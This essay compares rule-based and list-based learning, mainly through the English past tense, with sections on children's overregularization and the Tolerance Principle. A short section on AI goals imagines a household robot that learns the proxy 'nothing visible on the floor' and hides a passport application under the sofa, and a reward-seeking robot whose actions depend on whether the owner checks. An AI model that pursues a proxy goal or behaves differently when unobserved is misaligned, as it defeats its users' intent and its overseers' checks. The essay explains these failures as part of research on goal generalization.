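# Rules or Lists of Heuristics: How to Tell What a Model Has Learned, and How Its Goals Will Generalize

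## The English past tense and two ways to learn it

A learner generalizes when it applies what it learned from known cases to new ones. If it gets every known case right, it may have found a single compact rule that covers them all, or it may have collected many narrow heuristics that each cover a few. Both would give the same answers on the known cases, so we can tell them apart only by testing the learner on new ones.

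Psychologists, linguists and neural-network modellers have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly using the English past tense. The same question now comes up about the goals of artificial intelligence, since a system that learns from reward may end up guided by one general aim or by many local habits. Verbs are easier to start with because any English speaker can check the examples and nobody disputes the right answers.

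A *rule* is one operation that applies to every member of a category, even new members that are very unlike the known examples. A *heuristic list*, or patchwork, consists of many condition-response pairs, each of which works only for cases similar to the ones it came from.

### Regular and irregular verbs

A regular English verb forms its past tense with the suffix *-ed*, as in "walk" and "walked". The verb's last sound determines whether speakers pronounce the suffix as a *t* sound ("stopped"), a *d* sound ("climbed") or an extra syllable ("melted"). New verbs can join the regular class. *A Neural Network Model of the Past Tense*, a set of university course slides by Keller, Mollica and colleagues, lists "googled", "spammed" and "blogged" as examples.

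Irregular verbs form a closed list. Pinker, in *Words and Rules*, counts about 180 of them. Even verbs that rhyme can form the past tense differently. "Sink" becomes "sank", "slink" becomes "slunk", "think" becomes "thought", and "blink" is regular. Still, many irregulars fall into families such as "string", "sting", "swing" and "fling", whose members sound alike without sharing any one defining feature. "Stick–stuck" belongs with "sting–stung" although it lacks the final *ng*, while "bring" has the *ng* but becomes "brought".

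English irregular verbs have a low type frequency (the number of different words that follow a pattern) but a high token frequency (the total number of times those words occur). In the million-word sample that Pinker cites, the ten most frequent verbs ("be", "have", "do", "say" and so on) are all irregular, while about 98% of the thousand or so verbs that occur only once are regular. This is roughly what we would expect if irregular forms survive only where people hear them often enough to remember them.

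A speaker who says "walked" may have put "walk" and *-ed* together on the spot, or may have retrieved a stored copy after hearing the word thousands of times. The word sounds the same either way. *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (Berko, 1958) made the point with plurals. A child who says "witches" may have memorized the word, so the study used invented words. It showed children a picture of a creature called a "gutch", then a second one. A child who then said "gutches" could not have memorized the plural. Psychologists call this the made-up-word test, or wug test, after another of the creatures.

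Berko's figures suggest that memorized forms can make a learner seem to know a rule better than they do. 74% of the first-graders gave "melted" correctly, but only 33% gave "motted", the past tense of an invented verb that takes the same ending. Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, point out that several of the invented verbs resembled irregular ones ("mot" is close to "got"), which may explain part of the gap. Children's spontaneous speech also provides evidence. A child who says "goed" has applied the regular pattern to an exception, an error that linguists call overregularization, and is unlikely to have copied it from an adult.

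"Motted" and "goed" rule out one thing, a stored copy of that very word. They don't yet show that the child has a rule.

### Four hypotheses about the learner

The simplest learner is a lookup table, which stores pairs of stems and past tenses with nothing linking one pair to another. It returns "sang" for "sing", but has no entry for "spling", an invented verb that sounds like "cling", "fling" and "string". When the linguists Joan Bybee and Carol Moder asked students for the past tense of "spling", 44% said "splung", according to Prasada and Pinker, and about 80% gave an irregular form, either "splung" or "splang", according to Pinker. A lookup table therefore can't fully explain even the irregular verbs, which an older view treated as such a list, and nobody in the debate defends it as an account of the whole past tense.

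Analogy, or generalization by similarity to stored examples, handles this case well. The learner compares "spling" with every verb in memory, gives the closest ones the most weight, and copies how they form the past tense. "Cling", "fling" and "string" favour "splung", while "ring" and "spring" favour "splang". This learner has no instruction to "add *-ed*". It turns the invented verb "plip" into "plipped" because "clip", "flip", "grip" and "slip" all form their past tense that way. The neural network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986, which set off the modern debate, generalizes in broadly this way. An analogical learner should have trouble with a verb like "ploamph", which breaks the sound laws of English and has no close neighbours. It may still arrive at *-ed*, since regular verbs are so numerous, but with less confidence than for "plip".

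Albright and Hayes, in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, describe a learner that builds many rules, some broader than others. It starts from word pairs such as "miss–missed", which yields a rule for that word alone, "add *t* after *mis*". "Press–pressed" yields another. The learner then compares the two rules, keeps what they share and replaces the rest with a blank, which gives the broader rule "add *t* after anything that ends in a certain kind of vowel plus *s*". Over 4,253 verbs, this procedure produces a long list of rules, ranging from "change the vowel of *fling* to that of *flung* before *ng*" to "add *d*" with no condition.

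Each rule also gets a score. Its scope is the number of known verbs that meet its condition, its hits are the ones it gets right, and its reliability is hits divided by scope. In a toy vocabulary of 600 verbs, 100 of them irregular, the unconditional "add *d*" has a reliability of 500/600, or 0.83. The raw ratio would overrate a rule with a short record, so Albright and Hayes first smooth it,

$$p^* = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{scope} + 1},$$

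and then take a lower confidence limit,

$$p^* - z\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{\text{scope}}},$$

where *z* sets how severe the correction is. With *z* at 1.15, a rule that is right 5 times out of 5 drops to about 0.77, whereas 990 out of 1,000 stays near 0.99. For "spling" the learner offers both "splung" and "splinged", each with the score of the best rule that derives it. It still needs a separate memory for "sang", because on real verbs outside its training set it almost always ranks the *-ed* form first. Albright and Hayes call every item on the list a rule. Most of them are local, though, so the result is closer to a patchwork with one true rule at its wide end.

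Pinker's account has just one rule and a memory. If memory supplies a form such as "sang", that form blocks the rule. Otherwise, the rule adds *-ed* as the *default*, the response for cases that no stored item covers. An *exception* is a verb whose past tense speakers must store because the rule gets it wrong. The simplest version predicts that people will always turn "spling" into "splinged". They often don't, so Pinker makes the memory partly associative: "spling" is close enough to "string" and "fling" that it can call up "splung". "Ploamph" calls up nothing, so it takes *-ed* as readily as "plip" does.

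| Learner | "sing" | "spling" | "ploamph" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | sang | no answer | no answer |
| Analogy | sang | splung or splang, after the nearest verbs | probably *-ed*, but shakily, or an odd blend |
| Many local rules | sang, from memory | splung and splinged, each with a score | ploamphed, with the score of the best rule that covers it |
| One default plus exceptions | sang, from memory | splung if memory offers it, otherwise splinged | ploamphed, as readily as any regular verb |

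Once the memory is associative, "spling" no longer separates the default-plus-exceptions learner from its two serious rivals, since all three allow for some "splung". "Ploamph" is also an imperfect test. Although it is bizarre as a whole, it ends in an *f* sound, and every English verb that ends in *f*, *s*, *sh* or the *th* of "bath" is regular, so a narrow and very reliable rule already covers it.

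Ordinary-sounding regular verbs are a better test of whether people use many rules or one. If a single default rule produces all regular forms, a verb's sound should not affect how good its regular form seems. If many local rules produce them, the invented verb "blafe" should sound especially good with *-ed*, and "gude", which no very reliable rule covers, should sound less good with it. *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (Albright and Hayes, 2003) found that people's ratings of regular forms did depend on the verb's sound. A purely analogical model also did badly on the same data, because it sometimes favoured an implausible answer based on one very similar word.

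### What a learner computes, how, and how far it reaches

Saying that a speaker "knows the rule" could mean that the speaker computes a certain function, one that gives the right past tense for each verb. It could also refer to representation, meaning what the speaker has stored and which steps lead from the stem to the past tense. Or it could refer to extension, meaning what the speaker produces for verbs they have never met. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

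A table that listed every syllable a human mouth can produce, each with *-ed* attached, would match the default rule on every one-syllable verb anyone could invent, without containing a rule. Conversely, a learner could have an explicit rule that is too narrow to cover some new verbs. The rule "add *-ed* to any verb made of English sounds" gives no past tense for "to out-Bach", which ends in the German *ch*. Albright and Hayes note that speakers who can pronounce that sound agree on the verb's past tense, even though no ordinary English verb ends in it.

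Philosophers draw a version of the same distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* takes from Stephen Stich a contrast between knowing facts about particular sentences, such as that one is ambiguous, and knowing the general theory from which those facts follow. In the past-tense debate, McClelland and Patterson accept in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that much of what speakers say looks rule-governed, but they hold that rules only approximately describe this output and play no part in producing it.

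Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, show that regular behaviour reveals little about representation. They gave invented adjectives to GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, and checked whether it preferred to turn them into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. They then fitted two simpler learners to the same text, the rule learner of Albright and Hayes and an analogical one, and compared their choices with GPT-J's. Where English is regular (*-able* takes *-ity*, *-ish* takes *-ness*), the two learners matched GPT-J equally well, at 89.3% for *-able* and 99.7% for *-ish*, so these adjectives could not show which learner GPT-J resembles more. The learners differed only where usage varies. For adjectives in *-ous*, the best analogical version matched 70% of GPT-J's choices and the best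 rule version 66%, a modest gap.

### From verbs to goals

A system's *training distribution* consists of the cases it learns from, in the proportions in which they occur. A case is *out-of-distribution* if it differs from them in a way that matters to the behaviour. Each training run begins from a random starting point, its *seed*, and runs that differ only in seed can learn different solutions. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the system saved at one moment in its training.

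The point in training at which a model is examined can matter a good deal. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained small networks on a sine curve with one stretch shifted upward by 0.8, which amounts to a rule with a block of exceptions, and repeated the run with 20 seeds. The exceptions made up about 15% of the examples throughout training. Early on, the networks raised their predictions in that stretch by about 0.65 on average. This shift then fell to 0.43, back toward the plain curve, before recovering to nearly the full 0.8. Anyone who looked only at a checkpoint from the middle might have concluded that the networks were slow to learn the exceptions, when in fact they had fit them better earlier. The drop was larger when exceptions were rarer, and it hardly happened on one of the other curves Sabatelli tried.

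Describing systems that act requires a few more terms. A *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions that a system follows. *Reward* is the score that training gives to the system's behaviour and uses to adjust the policy. The *learned goal* is what the trained system's behaviour steers toward, which may differ from what training rewarded. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike training. In a well-known case, a game-playing agent learned to run to the end of the level when its designers wanted it to collect the coin there. *Reward-seeking* means choosing actions based on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

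A household robot that earns reward when its owner comes home to a tidy flat could learn any of four kinds of policy. The first is a lookup table, which repeats stored movements in rooms whose exact state the robot has seen before and is useless anywhere else. The second is analogy, where the robot treats a new mess like the most similar old one. The third is many local rules, such as "cups go in the dishwasher", "paper on the floor goes in the bin" and hundreds more, some of which hold in any home and some only in this one. The fourth is a default plus exceptions, where the robot has a single aim, to put every object back where it belongs, and a short list of things to leave alone, such as the half-finished jigsaw.

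Suppose a passport application is lying on the floor. The robot following a local rule about paper puts it in the bin. The robot with a single aim puts it on the desk if it learned the right aim. But it may have learned "nothing visible on the floor", a *proxy* that coincided with the intended aim in every training home. It would then put the application under the sofa, and it would hide things just as efficiently in an office or a hospital. A reward-seeking robot's choice would depend on whether it expected the owner to check. Researchers disagree about which of these forms a trained goal is likely to take.

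We cannot tell from good performance in training which of these policies the robot has learned. Reward depends only on what the robot does in the training homes, not on how its policy works internally or what it would do elsewhere, and all of these policies can leave those floors equally clear. To tell them apart, we have to find a situation in which they would act differently.

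## Theory: when a rule costs less than a list

Most theories explain why a learner ends up with a rule instead of a list by comparing how much storage or time each one takes. A rule takes less than a long list if it has few exceptions but not if it has very many, so there should be a break-even point in between. Legate and Yang (2012) trace the idea to the "evaluation measure" of early generative grammar, a procedure for deciding which generalizations a learner may extend to new items. The break-even point depends on whether the learner is saving storage or time.

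### Saving storage

*Description length* is the number of bits it takes to write down a rule or list together with its exceptions. Suppose a language has 1,000 verbs and ten possible past-tense endings. Specifying one of ten endings takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so listing every verb's ending takes about 3,322 bits.

Now suppose the rule "add *-ed*" costs 50 bits. Each exception must identify the verb (log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits) and its ending (3.32 bits), which makes about 13.3 bits. With *e* exceptions, the rule is shorter than the list when

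$$50 + 13.29\,e < 3322,$$

which holds up to 246 exceptions. English would pass easily. With Pinker's 180 irregular verbs, the rule and its exceptions would cost about 2,442 bits.

This calculation assumes that the learner already knows the verbs and keeps them in a fixed order, so neither description needs to specify them. It also assumes that all ten endings have codes of equal length and that the learner identifies exceptions one at a time. The 50-bit figure is also assumed.

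How the learner marks exceptions matters a lot. Instead of pointing to each exception, it could attach a yes-or-no flag to every verb. The flags take 1,000 bits however many exceptions there are, plus 3.32 bits for each exception's ending. With flags, the rule needs fewer bits than the list for up to 683 exceptions. But with only ten exceptions, flags bring the total to 1,083 bits, compared with 183 for pointing.

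A more efficient code can make the list shorter than the rule. If 90% of the verbs take *-ed* and the other nine endings share the rest equally, an efficient code gives *-ed* a very short symbol, and the whole list takes about 786 bits. The rule with 100 exceptions, each pointed to separately, takes 1,379 bits. But the list's code already has the default built into it, because it reserves its shortest symbol for *-ed*. A learner that tracks frequencies well can therefore get most of a rule's compression without storing anything we would recognize as a rule.

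These figures cover only the 1,000 known verbs. Adding a 1,001st verb would require another entry in the list but no change to the rule, but we need a further assumption to conclude that the learner will apply the rule to it.

### Saving time

The linguist Charles Yang compares rules and lists by processing time instead of length in bits. In *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, he calls a rule productive if learners extend it beyond the items they know. Under the Tolerance Principle, a rule over *N* items is productive if and only if it has at most *N*/ln *N* exceptions.

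The derivation imagines a speaker who finds a past tense by going down a list of verbs, most frequent first, at one step per verb. It assumes Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank: the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often. The probability that the speaker needs the word at rank *r* is then 1/(*r* *H*ₙ), where *H*ₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. Reaching that word takes *r* steps, so the two *r*'s cancel and every word adds the same 1/*H*ₙ to the average. For the full list, the average search time is

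$$T_{\text{list}} = \frac{N}{H_N} \approx \frac{N}{\ln N}.$$

With a rule, the speaker must check the exceptions first, since otherwise "go" would come out as "goed". Finding an exception takes *e*/*H*ₑ steps on average. A regular verb takes *e* steps, because the speaker has to go through all the exceptions before concluding that the verb isn't one. Yang weights these two times by the share of verbs in each group:

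$$T_{\text{rule}} = \frac{e}{N}\cdot\frac{e}{H_e} + \left(1-\frac{e}{N}\right)e.$$

When exceptions are a small share of the vocabulary, nearly all of this time comes from the regular verbs, and the total is close to *e*. So the rule is faster when *e* is below roughly *N*/ln *N*.

| Items | *N*/ln *N* | Exceptions allowed | Share of items | Exceptions allowed without the approximations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
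| 9 | 4.1 | 4 | 44% | 4 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 21 | 21% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 144.8 | 144 | 14% | 152 |

The last column compares the two search times directly, as *Intolerant Data* (Ma, Chodorow and Valian, 2022) did for the two larger vocabularies. The approximations make the principle slightly too strict, but not by enough to matter for English. Yang counts 1,022 verbs that occur in the past tense in five million words of speech to children. Of these, 127 are irregular, which is below the threshold of 147.

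In a small vocabulary, a rule can have a larger share of exceptions and still be faster than searching a list, because the average search covers more of a short list. It covers about 35% of a nine-word list but only 13% of a 1,000-word list, since speakers mostly want words near the top.

A learner can therefore adopt a rule early and drop it later. English allows "give them a book" but not "say them no", though children do say things like the second. Yang lists verbs of giving and telling by frequency. Of the 40 most frequent, 10 don't allow the pattern, just under the threshold of 10.8. Of the top 50, 16 don't, which is over the threshold of 12.8. A child who knows the shorter list should extend the pattern freely, then switch to memorizing which verbs allow it after learning the longer one.

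Description length gives a very different answer from the Tolerance Principle for small vocabularies. A list of nine verbs takes only 30 bits, so a 50-bit rule could never shorten the description, even with no exceptions. The Tolerance Principle doesn't count the length of the rule. If we cut that length to 3.3 bits, just enough to name one ending out of ten, description length also allows four exceptions among nine verbs. The two criteria differ mainly in the length they assign to the rule, and we have no independent way to measure that in a child.

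### When no single rule passes

If a rule has too many exceptions, the learner can narrow it and try again. Payne (2024), in *Morphological Generalization by Children & Computers*, gives an example with 11 verb forms, of which five end in *-ed*, four end in *-s* and two ("ate" and "thought") have neither. "Add *-ed*" has six exceptions, which is above the threshold of 4.6. But if the learner restricts the rule to the past tense, it applies to seven forms and has only two exceptions, "ate" and "thought", which is below the new threshold of 3.6. The learner can then look for a rule for the *-s* forms. Belth, Payne and colleagues (2021), in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*, turned this procedure into a computer program.

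Repeated narrowing can also make a rare pattern the default. German has five main plural endings, and *-s* covers only 13 of the 458 common nouns that Yang counted in speech to children. No ending comes close to meeting the threshold across all nouns. But each of the other four endings has few enough exceptions within classes defined by gender and final sound. Outside those classes, hardly any nouns are exceptions to *-s*, and *-s* isn't restricted to a class, so it becomes the default.

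Yang's learner therefore looks first for one general rule, then for local rules, and memorizes individual items where neither works. The result can be a mix of local rules and memorized items, but each local rule covers every member of its class, including members that sound nothing like the known ones.

The linguist Hans-Olav Enger objected that the principle could not allow minority rules. In *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, Yang (2023) uses this procedure to answer him. The answer works, but it makes the principle harder to refute, because an analyst who finds no productive rule under one classification can try another. To guard against this, Yang requires separate evidence that children know the classes in time to use them. German children, for example, master noun gender before plurals.

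### Does the derivation hold up?

Several critics, including Vsevolod Kapatsinski, Eva Wittenberg and Ray Jackendoff, doubted that a brain working in parallel would search a list item by item. Yang replied that parallel brains do produce serial behaviour, such as reciting the digits of pi. He also cited data on almost 40,000 words, in which frequency rank predicted recognition speed better than frequency did. That result fits a serial search but doesn't establish one because, as Yang notes, the logarithm of frequency, which other accounts use, is close to rank.

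Ma and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that the formula uses only the number of exceptions, while the search time also depends on which words they are. Their example has ten words and seven exceptions, far over the threshold of four. They mistakenly discount the exceptions twice, once by how often speakers use them and again by their share of the vocabulary. Correcting this reverses which arrangement favours the rule, but the objection still holds. Listing all ten words takes 3.42 steps on average. If the three regular words are the rarest, the rule takes 3.20 steps, which is faster than the list despite the seven exceptions. If they rank second, fifth and sixth in frequency, the rule takes 3.78 steps, which is slower.

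Equal frequencies are an even bigger problem for the argument from search time. With 16 equally common items, a full list takes 8.5 steps on average and a rule with 15 exceptions takes 8.4, so the argument would set almost no limit on exceptions. Yet Yang cites an experiment in which infants who heard 16 equally frequent sentences generalized with five exceptions but not with six, as *N*/ln *N* predicts. *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, by Schuler, Yang and Newport, used nine invented nouns and also found the predicted split between generalizing and not generalizing, even in a version where Yang's reasoning would have favoured the full list.

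Yang concedes most of this. He writes that the principle has been "unreasonably, and puzzlingly, effective", that its assumptions are never strictly true, and that nobody knows how a brain would implement it. The formula might still be a good empirical threshold, but if so, search time under Zipf's law is probably not the reason.

Natural speech supports the principle less than the experiments do. Ma and colleagues took recordings of eight children and counted the verbs each child had used up to the first overregularization, such as "seed" for "saw". By then the child must have had the rule, so the number of irregular verbs should have been below the threshold. This was true of only one child, Peter, who had 67 irregulars out of 424 verbs and a threshold of 70. Adam had 62 irregulars and a threshold of 53.5, and Eve had 36 and a threshold of 20.5. Yang had already noticed the mismatch for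 Adam and Eve and attributed it to sampling. That is plausible, since a few hours of recording will include most of the frequent verbs a child knows, which tend to be irregular, and miss many of the rarer regular ones. Because of this bias, such recordings can't confirm the principle either.

### Many different words or many repetitions

A high type frequency (many different words) favours a rule by either measure. In the first example, each new regular verb adds 3.3 bits to the list and nothing to the rule. In Yang's formula, each new one raises *N* without raising *e*.

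High token frequency, by contrast, favors storing a form. Hearing "went" for the thousandth time adds no new verb that a rule could cover, but it makes the stored form quicker to find. A very frequent verb is near the top of the list, so the learner finds it in one or two steps. To handle the same verb by rule, the learner must first search through every exception. This is why the rule won in the corrected ten-word example when the exceptions were common and the regulars were rare, which is roughly how English verbs are distributed. It also suggests why speakers might store a regular form such as "walked" even though they could easily build it.

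*Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics* (Kapatsinski, 2023) draws the same contrast without relying on a serial search. Type frequency measures how varied the contexts of a pattern are, and token frequency measures experience with one particular unit. *The role of entrenchment and schematisation* (Hržica, Košutar and colleagues, 2024), a study of Croatian preschoolers' overgeneralized verbs, likewise uses token frequency to measure how firmly a form is fixed in memory, and type frequency to measure how far the child has abstracted a general pattern.

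Researchers disagree about whether token frequency also affects productivity. Yang holds that it doesn't, as long as a word is common enough for children to learn it. Jarosz, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology*, taught adults invented languages and found that both type and token frequency mattered. Elsner and Smith, who studied people and neural networks, suggest that type frequency may serve only as a proxy for token frequency. The two are hard to separate in ordinary language because a pattern that applies to more words usually occurs more often.

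Repetition and variety are easier to separate in a network, where the experimenter controls every repetition. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, trained many copies of a small language model on sentences made of three nonsense words followed by the same three in a different order. Most sentences used one reordering, and the exceptions used another. After four passes through 4,000 sentences, the model had learned nothing it could apply to new words, but after ten passes it had learned substantially. Ten passes through 4,000 sentences gave about the same accuracy as four passes through 10,000. Both amount to 40,000 presentations, so for this model repetition could substitute for variety.

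The model also showed no threshold. Its accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions grew, with no significant drop at *N*/ln *N*. The word-order test was lenient, because it compared the main pattern with an order the model had never seen, so a model could pass without preferring the main pattern to the exceptions. But a second experiment, on strings of ones and zeros, compared the majority pattern with the minority one, and the decline was gradual there too. Small models trained from scratch may be a poor guide to large ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that a network will switch from list to rule at the threshold predicted by a theory of children's learning.

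### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

A network has no explicit budget of bits or search steps. If it tends toward compact solutions, that tendency must come from its architecture and training. One way to look for the tendency is to set a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at random and see which function it computes.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, did this with a small network that had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random settings would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and these tended to be simple ones, in the sense that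 the string of 128 outputs compressed well. The theory behind the experiment gives an upper limit on the probability of a function *f*,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where *K* is an estimate of the function's complexity and *a* and *b* don't depend on the function. Complicated functions must therefore be rare. Simple functions can be common, but the bound doesn't guarantee that any particular one is.

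Training adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), rather than choosing them at random. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared how often training arrived at a given function with how often random weights would produce it, counting only weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities tracked each other closely over many orders of magnitude. Much of the preference for simple functions therefore seems to exist before training starts.

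In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened some networks' bias toward simplicity by giving them larger initial weights, which made their outputs change erratically with small changes in the input. These networks could still fit their training data, but they generalized worse when the target function was simple. The researchers also explain that a mild bias would not be enough, because the number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity. Unless each function's probability falls about as fast, the many complicated functions that fit the data will outweigh the few simple ones.

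This is good evidence that networks are biased towards simple input-output functions, at least for the small logical tasks and image classifiers in these studies. It doesn't show how a network represents such a function, since a complicated set of weights can compute a simple function. A network with this bias can also still memorize exceptions when it needs them to fit its data. Some networks memorize their training cases first and switch to a general solution much later, which is known as grokking. One theory is that they switch because the general solution is more efficient.

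### Simple in which language?

The 50-bit figure for "add *-ed*" assumes a language that already has terms for "verb" and "add". Without them, the learner would need extra bits to define them. A program written in one general-purpose programming language can be converted to any other by adding a translator whose length doesn't depend on the program. The choice of language therefore hardly matters for very long descriptions, but the translator can easily be longer than a short rule.

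A network's description language depends on its architecture, its inputs and what it has already learned, and can differ sharply from ours. For example, a programmer can write one line of code that checks whether an odd number of switches in some chosen group are on. But Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed that standard training fails at this task when there are many switches, because the training signal carries almost no information about which switches belong to the group.

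The household robot's designers face the same difficulty. "Put every object back where it belongs" is short in English only because "belongs" stands in for a lot of knowledge about owners and their habits. For a network that starts from camera images, "nothing visible on the floor" may be much simpler to compute. If both aims earn the same reward in every training home, a preference for simplicity would favour the proxy. A network that had first learned from a large amount of text might already represent something close to "belongs", which would make the intended aim much simpler for it to learn. So even if the simplest policy is one with a single compact goal, which is disputed, that goal need not be the one the designers intended.

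## Recordings of children's speech

When a child who already says "went" begins to say "goed", a general pattern has overridden a special case that the child had right. Researchers had noted such errors since at least 1906, but few also counted the correct forms, so nobody could say how common the errors were. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, counted both in transcripts of 69 children's spontaneous speech, which contained 11,514 past-tense forms of irregular verbs. The monograph that followed, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), covers 83 children and 11,521 forms and reaches the same conclusions.

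### How often children make the error

The measure was the share of a child's irregular past tenses that came out regular:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{overregularizations}}{\text{overregularizations} + \text{correct irregular forms}}.$$

"Eated" and "ated" both count as errors, but "Yesterday I come" is excluded, because a child who leaves the tense off hasn't chosen between "came" and "comed". This exclusion matters most for very young children. If a toddler talking about past events says "came" nine times, "comed" once and plain "come" thirty times, the error rate is 10%, even though only nine of the forty verbs are right.

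The median error rate among the 25 children with individual records was 2.5%. Only three children had rates above 8%: Naomi (9%), April (13%) and Abe (23%). Abe's father, Stan Kuczaj, recorded him about once a week between the ages of two and a half and five, so Abe has a large effect on the totals. He produced 19% of the forms in the sample and 64% of the errors, and including him raises the pooled rate from 3.1% to 7.0%.

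These figures contradict a once-common textbook account, in which the child learns the rule and then says "comed" every time until "came" returns. Even Abe said "Daddy comed" and, a sentence later in the same recording, "a doctor came". The errors also fade slowly. *Why do children say “breaked”?* (Marcus, 1996) puts the error rate at 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first-graders, 1% for fourth-graders and about one in 25,000 for adults.

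### Correct, then wrong, then correct again

Psychologists call this sequence *U-shaped learning*, after the curve of percentage correct against age. For most children the U is so shallow that the first stage, in which they make no errors, could be an illusion. A child who errs 2% of the time from the start will probably still get all of the first few dozen recorded forms right.

Marcus and colleagues used a simple calculation to check whether children really get worse at irregular forms. If the error rate is a constant *p*, the chance that the first *n* forms are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A boy called Adam produced 424 correct irregular forms before his first error. At his overall error rate of 1.74%, the chance of a run that long is about 0.0006. A girl called Sarah produced 253, and at her own error rate the chance is about 0.0004. Eve produced only eight, which is too few to tell. The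 calculation treats each form as independent of the last. If children repeat themselves so much that forms come in matching pairs, the figures for Adam and Sarah rise to about 0.02, which is still low. So at least two children probably did get worse, and with verbs they knew. Adam had earlier used 15 of his 23 overregularized verbs correctly.

The sequence is easiest to follow in a single verb, "go". In *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) recorded a boy they call Brian for 330 hours between the ages of two and four, capturing about a tenth of what he said and heard. Brian first said "went" at two years and three months. Seven months later, after 21 recorded uses of "went", he first said "goed". Over the next two months he said "goed" 11 times and "went" 35 times. In the worst sample, three of his four attempts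 were wrong. Just after his third birthday, one in 15 was wrong, and after that the error disappeared. His mother had said "went" 1,040 times on tape before his first "goed", which suggests he had heard it roughly 10,000 times.

### A rule for when memory fails

Marcus and colleagues explain the errors by assuming that the default-plus-exceptions learner has an unreliable memory. When a child fails to retrieve "went", nothing blocks the rule, and the child says "goed". Adults do the same with words they have rarely or never heard. Someone who has never heard "shent", the past tense of the old verb "shend" (to shame), will probably say "shended". On this account, a three-year-old's memory of "threw" is weak, a bit like an adult's memory of "strove".

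The child must also have learned that English requires a past tense. Before that, a failed retrieval leaves a bare verb, as in "I sing yesterday". Marcus reports that errors began around the time children started to mark regular verbs reliably. Adam marked 8% of the regular verbs that needed it before his first error and 73% during the period of errors. Sarah went from 44% to 85%, and Eve from 11% to 66%. This fits the account, but any learner that had just picked up *-ed* would probably show the same timing, with or without a rule.

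Retrieval should fail most often for verbs that children rarely hear. Across Abe's 66 verbs, the correlation between a verb's error rate and the logarithm of how often his parents used its past tense was −0.45. The correlation was negative for all 18 other children Marcus and colleagues tested, and averaged −0.33. But almost every theory predicts this, since practice would strengthen a stored form in a network too.

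Similar-sounding verbs give a sharper test. If memory for irregular verbs is associative, "swing" and "fling" should help a child remember "stung". If children build regular forms by rule and don't store them, "heal" and "peel" should not make a child more likely to say "feeled". For each irregular verb, the researchers added up how often parents used irregular verbs that rhymed with it and changed in the same way, and, separately, how often they used regular verbs that rhymed with it. Verbs with higher irregular totals had lower error rates in nine of ten children, with an average correlation of −0.08 even after allowing for the verb's own frequency. For the regular totals, the average correlation was 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

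This contrast is the best evidence in the recordings for a separate rule, but it is weak. The protective effect of irregular verbs is tiny. When the researchers also counted regular verbs that shared only a final consonant, the average correlation was 0.05, and their significance test implies a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. They could easily have missed a pull from regular verbs that was just as strong as the protective effect.

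They also tested a proposal by Rumelhart and McClelland, whose network began to overregularize when its training suddenly included many more regular verbs. Children did not consistently show this pattern. The share of regular verbs in Sarah's estimated vocabulary grew by 8.3 percentage points every two and a half months before her first overregularization error, and by only 0.4 points afterwards. Adam's share grew slightly faster after his first error than before it.

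Brian's record fits the proposal better. Maslen and colleagues found that regular verbs overtook irregular ones in his speech at about two years and nine months, a month before he began making errors continually. Nearly all English nouns are regular, and his errors with plurals began three months earlier than his errors with verbs. But Brian is one child at an age when much else is changing, so the timing could be a coincidence.

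### What an average hides

Maratsos argued in *More overregularizations after all* (2000) that a low overall error rate could hide long periods in which a child got particular verbs wrong much of the time. An invented record of 500 past-tense forms shows how this can happen. Each cell gives the number of errors out of the number of forms.

| Verb | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Whole record |
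|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| say | 0/100 | 0/100 | 0/100 | 0/100 | 0/400 (0%) |
| go | 0/20 | 12/20 | 4/20 | 0/20 | 16/80 (20%) |
| throw | 0/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 8/20 (40%) |
| All three | 0/125 | 13/125 | 8/125 | 3/125 | 24/500 (4.8%) |

Four-fifths of the forms are of "say", which the child always gets right, so the pooled error rate is low even when the child often gets other verbs wrong. The overall rate of 4.8% looks like a typical preschooler's, but if we average the three verbs' own rates instead, we get 20%. In the second month the child says "goed" more often than "went", while the pooled rate is only 10.4%. In the third month the pooled rate falls to 6.4%, although the error rate on "throw" has risen from 20% to 80%.

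Abe's real record shows the same pattern. Marcus and colleagues list 280 of his past-tense forms of "say", of which three were errors. His 40 rarest verbs, each with fewer than ten recorded forms, add up to 152 forms, of which 89 (59%) were errors.

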